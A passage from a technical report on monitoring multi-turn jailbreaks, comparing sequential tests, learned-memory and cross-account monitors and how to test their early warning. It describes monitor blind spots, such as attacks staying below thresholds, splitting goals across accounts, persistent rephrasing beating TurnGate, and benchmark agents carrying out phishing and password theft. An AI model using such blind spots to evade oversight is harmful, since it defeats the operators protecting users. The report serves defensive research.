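Two invented sessions, both with *k* = 0.3 and an alarm level of 0.5, show the difference. An attacker escalates steadily in the first, and an ordinary user sends one odd message in the second.

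| Turn | Attacker's score | Attacker's *S* | Ordinary user's score | Ordinary user's *S* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The monitor flags the attacker at turn 4 and never flags the ordinary user. A limit of 0.7 on each message would miss the attacker and flag the ordinary user.

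*SafeDream* (2026) applies the method to jailbreaks. It first converts each risk score *r* to log-odds, ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, so one very confident check can raise the sum a lot in a single turn. If the sum is high but still below the alarm level, the system runs a more expensive analysis before deciding. Limiting that analysis to this range saves money, because most sessions never reach it.

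*SafeDream* sets the allowance to the average log-odds in harmless conversations. This is risky in long sessions, because if an ordinary turn is as likely to raise the sum as to lower it, nothing brings the sum back to zero and chance alone will make it wander upwards. After 25 turns it would typically exceed three times the usual variation between turns. Quality-control engineers commonly set the allowance halfway between the average they expect when all is well and the average they want to detect, so that ordinary readings lower the sum.

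No choice of *k* helps if the scores do not separate attackers from other users. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that a CUSUM monitor detected only 12% of jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 15% of clean conversations, which is worse than flagging at random.

Even if each warning is scored well, a running sum reduces the session's history to a single number. Once that number has fallen back to zero, a session with five old warnings looks the same as a new one. The sum also doesn't reflect how the warnings relate to each other. A question about the calendar followed by a request to email its contents to a stranger gets the same total as two unrelated warnings with the same scores.

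If scores run from 0 to 1 and *k* is 0.3, a single message adds at most 0.7 to the running total, so with an alarm level of 1.0 even the most blatant request can't trigger a flag when the total is at zero. An operator can address this by keeping a separate limit for single messages. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) instead proposes one formula that accounts for both the worst message and the build-up over the session, designed to run in a proxy (software that passes messages between user and model) without calling another language model.

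### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a test that weighs each warning by how informative it is. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, is the original statement. After each turn the monitor multiplies the likelihood ratios of everything it has observed:

*R* = LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₜ

If *R* reaches an upper limit, the monitor flags the session. If it falls to a lower limit, the monitor declares the session ordinary and stops checking. In between, it waits for another turn. Wald's approximations give the limits directly from the error rates that the operator wants. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a recall of 80%:

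upper limit = recall / false-alarm rate = 0.80 / 0.001 = 800

lower limit = (1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.20 / 0.999 ≈ 0.2

Suppose each turn adds an independent warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 5. The ratios multiply to 5, 25, 125, 625 and then 3,125, so the monitor flags the session at turn 5. It would take ten turns if each sign had a ratio of 2, and seventeen if each had a ratio of 1.5, like the invented vague opener.

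Those are best cases, because they assume the sign appears every time. Suppose it appears in 50% of an attacker's turns and 10% of an ordinary user's. Its presence has a likelihood ratio of 50/10 = 5, but its absence has a ratio of 50/90, so each turn without the sign multiplies *R* by about 0.56. An attacker who shows the sign in half of their turns would take more than a dozen turns to reach 800, while a Crescendo attack usually takes fewer than ten.

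Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average of any test that chooses between two fully specified alternatives and has equally low error rates. If it is too slow, a different stopping rule would not help much, so the operator has to find better warning signs or accept more errors.

If the upper limit on the session score is 1,000 and the likelihood ratios are right, an ordinary session has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching the limit and causing a false alarm, no matter how long it lasts. A fixed limit on each message gives no such guarantee, because every additional turn is another chance for a false alarm.

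The lower limit is dangerous in a chat because it can clear a patient attacker before the attack begins. In the example above, three quiet turns bring *R* down to 0.17, and the monitor would clear the user. Wald's test assumes that a user is adversarial from the start or not at all. A cumulative sum can avoid that assumption by adding the logarithm of each likelihood ratio in place of *x* − *k*. Since the sum restarts from zero rather than clearing anyone, it can still detect a user who turns hostile at turn 15. But the operator loses the guarantee for the whole session, because an ordinary conversation will set off the alarm by chance if it runs long enough.

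### Warnings that share a cause

Multiplying the warnings' likelihood ratios is valid only if the warnings are independent among attackers and among ordinary users, meaning that within each group one warning does not make another more likely. Warnings from the same session seldom meet this condition. A nurse asking about drug doses may trigger a medical check in every message. A user who is wrongly refused may reword the request and trigger another warning. Two checks may react to the same phrase, particularly if they were trained on the same data.

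Treating related warnings as independent can greatly overstate the evidence. In the last example, an ordinary user showed the sign in 10% of turns. If the warnings were independent, five in a row would occur in one ordinary session in 100,000. But suppose that 1% of ordinary users work on a subject that triggers the check every time, and the other 99% trigger it in about 9% of their turns. The overall rate is still 10%, yet five in a row now occur in about 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary sessions. If attackers' warnings are independent, about 3.1% of adversarial sessions show five in a row. The true likelihood ratio of the pattern is therefore about 3, which makes five warnings in a row weaker evidence than a single warning. A monitor that multiplied the individual ratios would get 3,125 and flag all 1,000 of those ordinary sessions.

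Patil makes a similar calculation for layers of defence. If four layers fail independently in 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of cases, an attack gets past all of them 0.045% of the time. If the failures are strongly correlated, Patil's table gives 8.2%, although the formula alongside it gives about 4.3%. The inputs are all estimates rather than measurements, but even 4.3% is almost a hundred times the rate for independent failures.

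Some per-turn scores already include evidence from earlier turns, so adding them up counts that evidence more than once. Hu and colleagues, for example, define their per-turn score as the probability of a jailbreak given the whole conversation so far. If a suspicious sentence at turn 2 also raises the scores at turns 3, 4 and 5, a cumulative sum counts it four times. An operator should compare this kind of score directly with the threshold instead of adding it up.

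For scores that cover only the new message, the operator can use only the strongest warning from each message and count a recurring subject once. Neither step removes all the dependence. It is safer to calculate *R* for a large set of ordinary sessions and measure what share reach 800. If the share is 1% rather than 0.1%, the operator should raise the limit, whatever Wald's formula gives.

### Learned memory

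A monitor can also learn from examples how to combine the turns, without anyone assigning points or likelihood ratios. DeepContext, the stateful monitor introduced earlier, does this in three stages.

The first stage turns each new message into an embedding. Albrethsen and colleagues use BERT, a relatively small language model, and fine-tune it on safety data. They also train it to give more weight to words that matter for a particular task, such as detecting jailbreaks, before it condenses the message into 1,024 numbers. A general-purpose embedding would mostly record the message's topic, which a legitimate security question and an attack can share.

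The second stage updates the memory, a state of 2,048 numbers. The component that does this is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. It computes a proposed new state and then mixes it with the old one:

*h*(now) = (1 − *z*) × *h*(one turn ago) + *z* × *h*(proposed)

Each number in the state has its own update gate, *z*, which is between 0 and 1 and depends on the new message and the old state. Suppose a number is 0.8 after a suspicious turn and the proposed value is 0. With *z* = 0.1 the new value is 0.72, so most of the old value remains, and with *z* = 0.9 it is 0.08. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much the old state affects the proposed value. A trust counter restores the same 0.5 after every benign turn, but the GRU can learn which benign turns should erase a suspicion and which should leave it in place.

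In the third stage, a classifier calculates a risk score from the state and the embedding of the current message. The embedding goes directly to the classifier because repeated mixing can smooth out a strong signal.

Albrethsen and colleagues trained the system on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious. Their training method gives the most weight to examples the model classifies poorly. An example counts for 1% of its normal weight if the model already assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer, and 25% if it assigns 0.5.

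An operator should not read the session score as the probability that a user is an attacker. Even if a score of 0.9 correctly meant a 90% probability in data where 20% of conversations are malicious, the same evidence would imply a probability of only about 3.5% on a service where 0.10% of sessions are adversarial. The difficulty weighting distorts the scores further.

The published equations also give the encoder the user's messages but not the system's replies. That could be a serious gap, because Salmani and Lewis found that replies got worse while the attacker's messages looked safer. Albrethsen and colleagues mention a few false positives in complex function-calling sessions, where agents use tools and the detector apparently flagged technical complexity as malicious code.

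### Rereading the conversation

The last option is to give a language model the conversation so far at every turn and ask it whether the user is attacking the system. This method needs no hand-written scoring rule, and the model can detect that a request at turn 6 makes sense only given an answer at turn 2.

Rereading the whole transcript at every turn takes much more computation as a session gets longer. In a session of 20 turns with 500 tokens (word fragments) each, a monitor that reads each turn once processes 10,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything at each turn processes 105,000. Software can reuse some earlier calculations when the beginning of the transcript has not changed, but operators still pay to run a large model on every turn of every session.

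| Method | Work at each new turn | Time per turn | What a reviewer can inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count, trust counter, cumulative sum, Wald's test | A few sums, after a check has scored the message | Negligible, apart from the check | Every warning and what it added |
| Learned memory | Encode one message and update the state | 19 ms for DeepContext | A score for each turn, without reasons |
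| Rereading by a language model | Process the whole conversation again | 43 to 317 ms for four models | A written explanation, if the operator asks for one |

The times come from Albrethsen and colleagues, who sell DeepContext. The 317-millisecond time is for GPT-5 Nano and includes the delay of sending data to a cloud service. Their paper lists Granite Guardian at 125 milliseconds in one place and 1,430 in another, so the range is uncertain. DeepContext took 474 milliseconds on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

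A written explanation is much easier for a reviewer to use than 2,048 numbers. Albrethsen and colleagues call their stored state a compact audit trail, but an auditor could not tell from it which message caused the alarm. A language model's explanation can be plausible but have little to do with its decision, so a reviewer should check it against the warning logs and the transcript. *Breaking the Assumptions* points out that a model monitoring the conversation could itself become a target, because it reads text the attacker wrote.

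Some compromises require less computation. Hu and colleagues limit a conversation to its last 24 messages of up to 256 tokens each. A standard model reading these as one text would compare every token with every other, making about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Their system first encodes each message separately, which takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer. It then looks for patterns across the 24 summaries, returning to individual words when a summary is not enough. In their tests, it had about half the false-positive rate of Claude Opus 4.7, a large general-purpose model, though they work for a security vendor and were testing their own product. *Peak + Accumulation* describes another approach, Defensive M2S, which compresses the conversation into a single message before classifying it. It reportedly achieved 93.8% recall while using 94.6% fewer tokens.

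An operator can run a cumulative sum on every session and call a language model only when the sum enters a middle range. The language model then adds little computation overall, but the operator never runs it on attacks that keep the sum below that range.

### Keeping state across sessions and accounts

Every method so far starts over when the user opens a new conversation. That matters because, as Deshmukh and colleagues found, users who repeated a refused story request had more success in a new conversation than in the old one.

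The simplest remedy is to attach the score to the account. A trust counter could start the next session where the last one ended, perhaps with some recovery for the time in between. This works poorly for shared logins, where one person's warnings count against everyone else, and it does nothing about people with several accounts. Keeping records longer also reduces users' privacy.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, link activity by content instead of by account. They tested simulated attacks that divided a harmful cybersecurity task among several accounts so that each transcript looked harmless alone. Their monitor handles each new request in four steps:

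1. A standard monitor, the language model GPT-4.1 mini, reads the current context and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system turns the context into an embedding and compares it with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar contexts from all users. It assigns the request to related clusters, or starts a new cluster if nothing is similar enough.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious contexts, with duplicates removed. The system adds up the highest scores, so several moderate warnings from different accounts can together exceed the threshold.
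4. If the cluster exceeds the threshold, or the new request is itself suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, the language model reads the collected evidence and decides whether to allow the request.

The evidence consists of a summary of the cluster and, for each stored context, a score, a session identifier and shortened text. Under its instructions, the model should treat similar suspicious activity in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, and should not refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises.

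Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier transcript, and few requests reach the fourth step. Brown and colleagues report that the added delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

The attacks were hidden among harmless coding and web-browsing conversations, with 10 or 100 harmless ones for each attack conversation. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

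| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | One context at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One context at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One context at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

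With recall held at 85%, linking the accounts cut the false-positive rate by about half, but many false alarms remain. In one example, Brown and colleagues set 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. A false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean refusals in about 400 of the harmless conversations, and 4.30% would mean about 1,170. Attack conversations made up about 1% of that traffic, ten times the 0.10% prevalence used in this report's invented examples. Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, so the figures may be optimistic for a big service.

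The traffic came from public collections of agent conversations, not from real customers. Brown and colleagues also classed exploit tasks from security competitions as forbidden, which many operators would not do. Grouping people by what they ask is particularly dangerous for innocent users, because thirty students working on the same security assignment could end up in one cluster and look like a coordinated campaign. An early version of the monitor kept ambiguous examples for too long and produced many false positives. In response, Brown and colleagues removed duplicates and showed the model only the most suspicious contexts.

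The researchers then had six people attack the monitor over two months, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. To their surprise, it also detected ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same text across accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate was higher in the next 6,000 tokens than in the first 2,000, but did not keep rising after that.

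## Testing whether a monitor gives early warning

A session score that perfectly separates attacks from ordinary conversations after they end can still be useless as an early warning. To find out when a monitor would have raised an alarm, a tester has to replay stored conversations one turn at a time, showing the monitor only the turns so far.

### Replaying a conversation turn by turn

The tester gives the monitor the first turn and records the session score, then adds one turn at a time and records the score after each, until the conversation ends. Each shortened version of the conversation is a prefix, and the first flag is the earliest prefix whose score reaches the threshold. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) let each monitor keep scoring after it would have flagged the conversation, and stored every score so they could try any threshold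 later without running the models again.

The table shows five invented sessions and a threshold of 0.6.

| Session | Score after each turn | First flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack A | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | Turn 3 |
| Attack B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 | Never |
| Attack C | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | Turn 5 |
| Ordinary D | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Turn 2 |
| Ordinary E | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | Never |

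The monitor flags two of the three attacks, at turn 4 on average, and one of the two ordinary sessions, session D. A test that used only the final scores would have given the same recall and no false positives, because session D's score had fallen back to 0.1 by the end. In live use, the monitor would have flagged that user at turn 2. A single flag at any turn makes an ordinary session a false positive, so the tester has to compare the threshold with each session's highest score, not its last.

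The replay also has to hide anything that a live monitor could not know, such as how long the session will last. The tester should record whether the monitor scores a turn before or after the user receives the reply, because a flag at turn 3 may be too late if the system has already sent its third reply.

A replay of a stored conversation is realistic only up to the first flag. If the monitor had blocked the user at turn 3, the user probably wouldn't have sent the same fourth message.

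### Short delays and missed attacks

Average detection delay is easy to misread because it leaves out sessions that the monitor never flags. A monitor can therefore achieve a very short average delay by catching only the obvious attacks.

The DeepContext test shows how this happens. Albrethsen and colleagues ran ten monitors on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. The table lists eight of the monitors. The last column contains estimates calculated from the paper's recall and precision figures, not values the paper reports.

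| Monitor | Attacks caught | Average turn of first flag | Harmless conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepContext | 83% | 4.24 | 3.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 5.83 | 5.0% |
| Granite Guardian | 57% | 5.03 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 55% | 5.73 | 3.4% |
| Google Model Armor | 54% | 4.56 | 8.3% |
| AWS prompt attack guardrails | 40% | 5.61 | 18.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 3.12 | 1.8% |
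| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 8.00 | 1.8% |

Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, had the shortest average delay, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the attacks. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that it mainly detects blatant attacks, which keeps its average delay low. If DeepContext had caught the same 36% of attacks at the same turns, and another 47% at turn 5.1 on average, it would have been at least as fast on every attack. Its average delay would still have been the 4.24 in the table, more than a turn worse than Qwen3Guard's.

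One remedy is to report the share of all attacks that the monitor has flagged by turn 1, turn 2, turn 3 and so on. Missed attacks stay in the denominator, so a monitor doesn't score better by missing the difficult ones. An operator who knows that attacks on the service usually succeed by turn 4 can look up the figure for turn 3. Readers can't calculate these shares from published averages.

Qwen3Guard flagged about half as many harmless conversations as DeepContext, so part of its low recall may come from a stricter threshold. A looser threshold would probably have caught more attacks, and some of them sooner. Granite Guardian and GPT-5 Nano are fairer comparisons because their false-positive rates were close to DeepContext's. Both caught far fewer attacks than DeepContext and took longer to detect the ones they caught.

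This is a good result for DeepContext, but the test favours it in several ways. Albrethsen and colleagues were testing their own company's product. Some of the training data is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how closely it resembles the test conversations. A third of the test attacks came from two collections that had also supplied training examples. The researchers kept the test conversations out of the training data, but the monitor could still have learned the style of those collections.

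The attacks were also longer than the harmless conversations, with a median of 7 turns versus 4 and a maximum of 49 versus 18. This difference alone can make a monitor look better than it is. An alarm that went off at random on 10% of turns would flag 52% of seven-turn attacks and 34% of four-turn harmless conversations, which looks like weak detection. The difference in length is unlikely to explain all of DeepContext's 83% recall, given how few harmless conversations it flagged. Measuring how much it contributes would require repeating the test with attacks and harmless conversations of equal length.

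### When conversation length gives the answer away

Ozmen and Majumdar encountered and measured this problem in PsychoPass while separating successful Crescendo attacks from failed ones. They embedded every message and treated the conversation as a path from one embedding to the next. A classifier then used features of the path, such as its total length and whether it doubled back.

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.991, but a classifier that called every eight-turn conversation a failure could do almost as well. An attack stopped as soon as an automated judge decided it had succeeded, and otherwise continued to the limit of eight turns. Every failure therefore lasted eight turns, while successes lasted 3.3 on average.

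Deleting the number of turns from the data made no difference, and the AUROC stayed at 0.991. The reason is that other features contain the same information. The total length of the path, for example, is

*L* = |*v*₂ − *v*₁| + |*v*₃ − *v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ − *v*ₙ₋₁|

where each *v* is the embedding of one message. Every extra message adds another distance, so *L* is nearly as good as a turn counter. When Ozmen and Majumdar removed the turn count, the classifier relied on *L* instead.

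This kind of accuracy has no value for early warning, because at turn 3 nobody knows whether the conversation will end at turn 4 or turn 8.

To remove the effect, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each one to its first six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the classifier and the type of embedding. They then cut the conversations further and compared their method with Llama Guard 4.

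| Turns available | AUROC, path features | AUROC, Llama Guard 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

After two turns, the path classifier at its default threshold flagged 59% of the attacks that later succeeded. The paper's precision figure implies that it also flagged roughly 38% of those that failed, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. This is close to the hypothetical ratio of 1.5 for a vague opener.

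The comparison with Llama Guard is less informative than it looks because Llama Guard classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Ozmen and Majumdar did not train it to predict which attacks would work. All of these users were attackers, so a monitor that correctly flagged every one of them at turn 1 would still score 0.5 here.

The AUROC might also be lower against ordinary users, who are missing from these data. The path features may show that the system is yielding to the attack, as Ozmen and Majumdar interpret some of them. An ordinary conversation in which the system becomes steadily more helpful might follow a similar path.

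Equalising the length also changed which attacks were in the test. By the paper's percentages, about 5,237 of the 7,525 attacks succeeded and 2,288 failed. The six-turn set has 2,926 conversations, of which about 641 (21.9%) are successes. So nearly all the failures remained, but only about 12% of the successes. The other 88% had succeeded before turn 6 and dropped out, so the equalised results don't cover the attacks for which early detection is most urgent.

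A tester could compare conversations at the same turn instead of setting a minimum length, so that fast attacks count for as long as they last. At turn 2, the comparison would include every conversation that had reached turn 2, however it ended. At turn 3, it would include every conversation still running, and so on.

The recorded conversations also differ from real sessions because they leave out some refusals. When the system refused a request, the simulated attacker could delete that exchange and try again, up to twice per attack. A live monitor would see these refusals and the rewording that followed, and both are among the better-measured warning signs.

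### What an AUROC of 0.61 would be worth

Even if the AUROC of 0.61 held for distinguishing attackers from ordinary users, an operator would have to convert it into recall at a tolerable false-positive rate to judge how useful the monitor would be in practice. That conversion requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

Ozmen and Majumdar use the simplest assumption in their own analysis. The scores of each group follow a normal distribution, and both distributions have the same width. The only thing that matters is then *d′*, the distance between the two averages measured in standard deviations, and

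AUROC = Φ(*d′* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a *d′* of 3.35, and 0.70 corresponds to 0.74. Ozmen and Majumdar compare the squares of these values to conclude that length accounted for about 95% of the original separation.

For an AUROC of 0.61, *d′* is 0.40. If the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the ordinary average, which is 1.93 above the attackers' average. So

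recall = 1 − Φ(2.33 − 0.40) = 1 − Φ(1.93) ≈ 0.027

At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary users, the monitor would flag about 3% of attackers. At the same threshold, an AUROC of 0.70 would raise recall to about 6%, and 0.90 would raise it to about 30%. Real scores may not follow the normal distributions assumed here, and a few attackers with very distinctive openings could push recall above these values. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that flag half of all users, but an operator can only use the strict ones. A test report should therefore give recall at the false-positive rate the operator intends to accept.

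### The turn that makes harm possible

To judge whether a monitor that flags at turn 4 on average is early enough, an operator needs to know how quickly attacks succeed. DeepContext's average of 4.24 turns is later than the 3.3 turns that a successful attack took in the PsychoPass data. The attacks differ, so this comparison does not prove that DeepContext would be too late.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, compare it with the first turn at which the user would have enough information to do harm. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation so far, the newest user message and the reply that the system has drafted but not yet sent. It then either passes the reply or blocks it. For a harmful goal *g*, the deadline is

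*t*\* = the first turn at which the conversation, including the drafted reply, is enough for a capable person to achieve *g*

If the conversation never reaches that point, *t*\* is infinite. *t*\* depends on the system's reply as well as the user's question. If two users send identical messages, but the system gives one working details and the other a general explanation, only the first user reaches *t*\*.

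To get labelled examples, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. It tried alternative questions, backtracked after refusals, and stopped when an automated evaluator judged that the attacker had enough information. They also generated harmless conversations from legitimate requests that share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones. This produced 8,000 conversations of each kind, and they held back some of the starting requests for testing.

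| Monitor | Blocked at *t*\* | Blocked earlier | Missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| Same base model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2, full conversation and drafted reply | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
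| GPT-OSS-120B, asked about the user's intention | 31.7% | 63.8% | 4.5% | 97.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B stopped more attacks than any other monitor in the table, but it did so by blocking almost everyone. Llama Guard 3 blocked almost no one. The model in the second row had the same starting point as TurnGate, but its training labels marked whole conversations as harmful or harmless, not specific turns. It stopped more attacks than TurnGate but also blocked more than twice as many harmless conversations. Training on turn labels seems to make a monitor wait for evidence before blocking.

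Seeing the drafted reply alone was not enough for a monitor to catch most attacks. GPT-5.2 had the same information as TurnGate but not its training, and it missed 78.7% of the attacks.

Whether an early block is a mistake depends on what the operator wants. Shen and colleagues penalize early blocks because nothing dangerous has happened yet and the user may be harmless. They also calculate versions of the score that give early blocks partial credit. In one version, a block at turn 3 earns half a point if *t*\* is turn 6. TurnGate's early blocks averaged 0.46 points on this scale, so they typically came a little less than halfway to *t*\*.

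An operator looking for hostile users might welcome those blocks, since the users were attackers and the monitor stopped them well before the deadline. But TurnGate also blocked one in six harmless conversations on the same subjects (last column), and a monitor that blocks early, on little evidence, will block more harmless users. Acting on little evidence does less harm if a flag only puts the session on a watch list.

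Shen and colleagues also let the attacker rephrase or change course after each block, which isn't possible in a replay. With five attempts per goal, the attacker beat TurnGate 26% of the time, and with 25 attempts it succeeded in a little under 68% of cases. The strongest of the other defences they report for 25 attempts let through about 77%. TurnGate's 17.7% miss rate in the replay therefore greatly understates how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

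### A window instead of a deadline

TurnGate's *t*\* is a single turn, whereas Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford use an interval they call the harm window. The window begins when an agent first commits to doing anything harmful and ends when the agent takes the action that completes the harmful goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

In one example, a user has an agent steal passwords from a company's staff. The conversation has 72 messages, numbered from 0, and the user mixes the harmful requests with harmless ones. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and agrees to send it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. It does not start when the agent drafts the email, although a cautious reviewer might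 well have stopped the agent there.

The benchmark has about 6,200 conversations. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, which the paper calls a decomposition attack. This type matters for detecting hostile users. In others, the harmful instruction arrives in a tool result, such as an email the agent reads. The rest are harmless controls and copies of the decomposition attacks in which the agent refuses to continue.

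Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. They calculated ordinary recall, which counts a flag at any point, and timed recall, which requires the first flag to be in the window. For both measures, the monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. The table shows results on decomposition attacks for five configurations that used the same language model, Gemma 4 26B.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Ordinary recall | Timed recall |
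| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, for harmful intent | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| User messages and tool results, for a harmful goal | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| The whole conversation, but judging only the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model call picked out as suspicious | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor with the highest ordinary recall raised its first flag within the window in only one in six attacks. Across the configurations that could stay within the 10% limit, ordinary recall ranged from 78% to 96% and timed recall from 6% to 50%. Another model, Qwen3.6 27B, did somewhat better, but its best configuration reached a timed recall of only 54%.

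Nearly all of the difference came from early flags rather than late ones. For example, the monitor that judged the whole conversation for intent raised its first flag before the window in 57% of the attacks, often in response to the user's request immediately before the agent's first harmful step. Extending the window back by four messages raised timed recall by 14 to 27 percentage points in the five configurations checked. The researchers also read 21 of the early flags. Many were triggered by preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one case nothing harmful had happened.

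So the gap does not mean that monitors react too slowly. Much of what the benchmark counts as failure could be success for an operator who wants to identify hostile users in the first few turns. The window starts with the agent's behaviour because Pramod and colleagues want a monitor that stops harmful actions without interrupting useful work. For a monitor that watches users, the window would start earlier, at the first message that gives a reasonable person grounds for suspicion. No one has labelled that point in this benchmark, so its results can't show how many of the early flags were justified.

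In some conversations, the agent refuses at the first harmful step. The benchmark counts any flag on these conversations as a false positive because the agent did nothing wrong. With most of the models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of them. Those flags are correct if the operator's label is "attempted attack", but they are errors if the label is "successful attack".

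Judging users by everything in the transcript is risky when attacks arrive through a tool, because the user is innocent. In these tests, the harmful conversations and their controls both contain the malicious instruction and differ only in whether the agent obeys it. The monitor that judged the whole conversation for intent could not tell them apart, with an AUROC of 0.52, and even at its strictest threshold it flagged 63% of the controls. When Pramod and colleagues told the same model to judge only the agent's latest action, the AUROC rose to 0.985. Operators who score users should at least separate the text a user typed from the text that tools brought in, or the monitor may blame someone for an email they received.

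Some of the timed recall figures are too high because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold on the same conversations they used to measure recall. When they fixed the threshold in advance on separate data, timed recall for decomposition attacks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The conversations are also synthetic, and one model wrote all of the agent's messages and the tool results. Language models marked the start of the window, where an error of one or two messages can change whether a flag counts. In a check of 40 conversations, two of these models chose exactly the same message 67.5% of the time.

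### How hard the ordinary conversations are

A false-positive rate depends on the harmless conversations in the test at least as much as on the monitor. Two of these studies tested the same model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, on different harmless conversations.

To measure false alarms, Albrethsen and colleagues used general chat, function calls, instruction-following tasks and conversations with a helpful assistant. Their figures imply that Qwen3Guard flagged about 1.8% of these conversations. Shen and colleagues used harmless questions about chemistry and cybersecurity, and Qwen3Guard blocked 13.7%. It also caught fewer attacks in their study, 21% compared with 36% in the first. The studies formatted the conversations differently, so the subject matter may not explain the whole difference. Still, an operator who relied only on the first study could greatly underestimate the number of false alarms.

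Neither set suits every service. Chemistry questions would be a poor test for a bakery's ordering bot, where most real false alarms would come from vague requests, failed tool calls and owners testing their own settings. A useful test set for that bot would include many such sessions from its own logs, along with the harmless cases most like an attack, such as a customer who rewords an order three times after a wrong refusal.

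The tester should then report the two groups separately. If 2% of sessions on a service are difficult in this way, and the monitor wrongly flags 15% of those and 0.5% of the rest (all invented figures), the overall false-positive rate is 0.79%. A test set made up half of difficult sessions would give 7.75% for the same monitor. The 0.79% rate predicts the number of false alarms on the service, but the 7.75% rate is more informative about which users will be wrongly flagged.

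### A checklist for testing

Before relying on a monitor for early warning, an operator can check the following points.

- Mark the latest turn in each attack at which a flag would still help. Have two people mark a sample independently, since even a clear definition leaves room for disagreement.
- Keep related conversations together when dividing them into training and test data. Shen and colleagues generated 20 conversations from each starting request and put all 20 on the same side. Their 1,200 or so harmful test conversations therefore come from only about 60 requests, and the results are less certain than the larger number suggests.
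- Fix the threshold on separate data before running the test. Compare monitors at the same false-positive rate, and choose a rate that the service could tolerate. Some monitors can't reach a strict one at all, because they give the maximum score to too many harmless conversations. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit from 10% to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma had no usable threshold.
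- Replay every session from the first turn and count a flag at any turn. Report the share of all attacks flagged by each turn, alongside any average delay.
- Check what a monitor that knows only the turn number would achieve. If it does well, the test is measuring length.
- Test on a kind of attack that was not in the training data. TurnGate missed 20.8% of cybersecurity attacks when Shen and colleagues trained it on cybersecurity, and 50.3% when they trained it on chemistry. In the other direction, misses rose from 11.8% to 41.2%, and blocked harmless conversations rose from 2.6% to 26.1%.
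- Let some attackers see that the system has blocked them and try again, ideally people as well as programs.
- Use enough ordinary sessions. If a monitor flags none of 800, its true false-positive rate could still be almost 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 sessions without a single flag.
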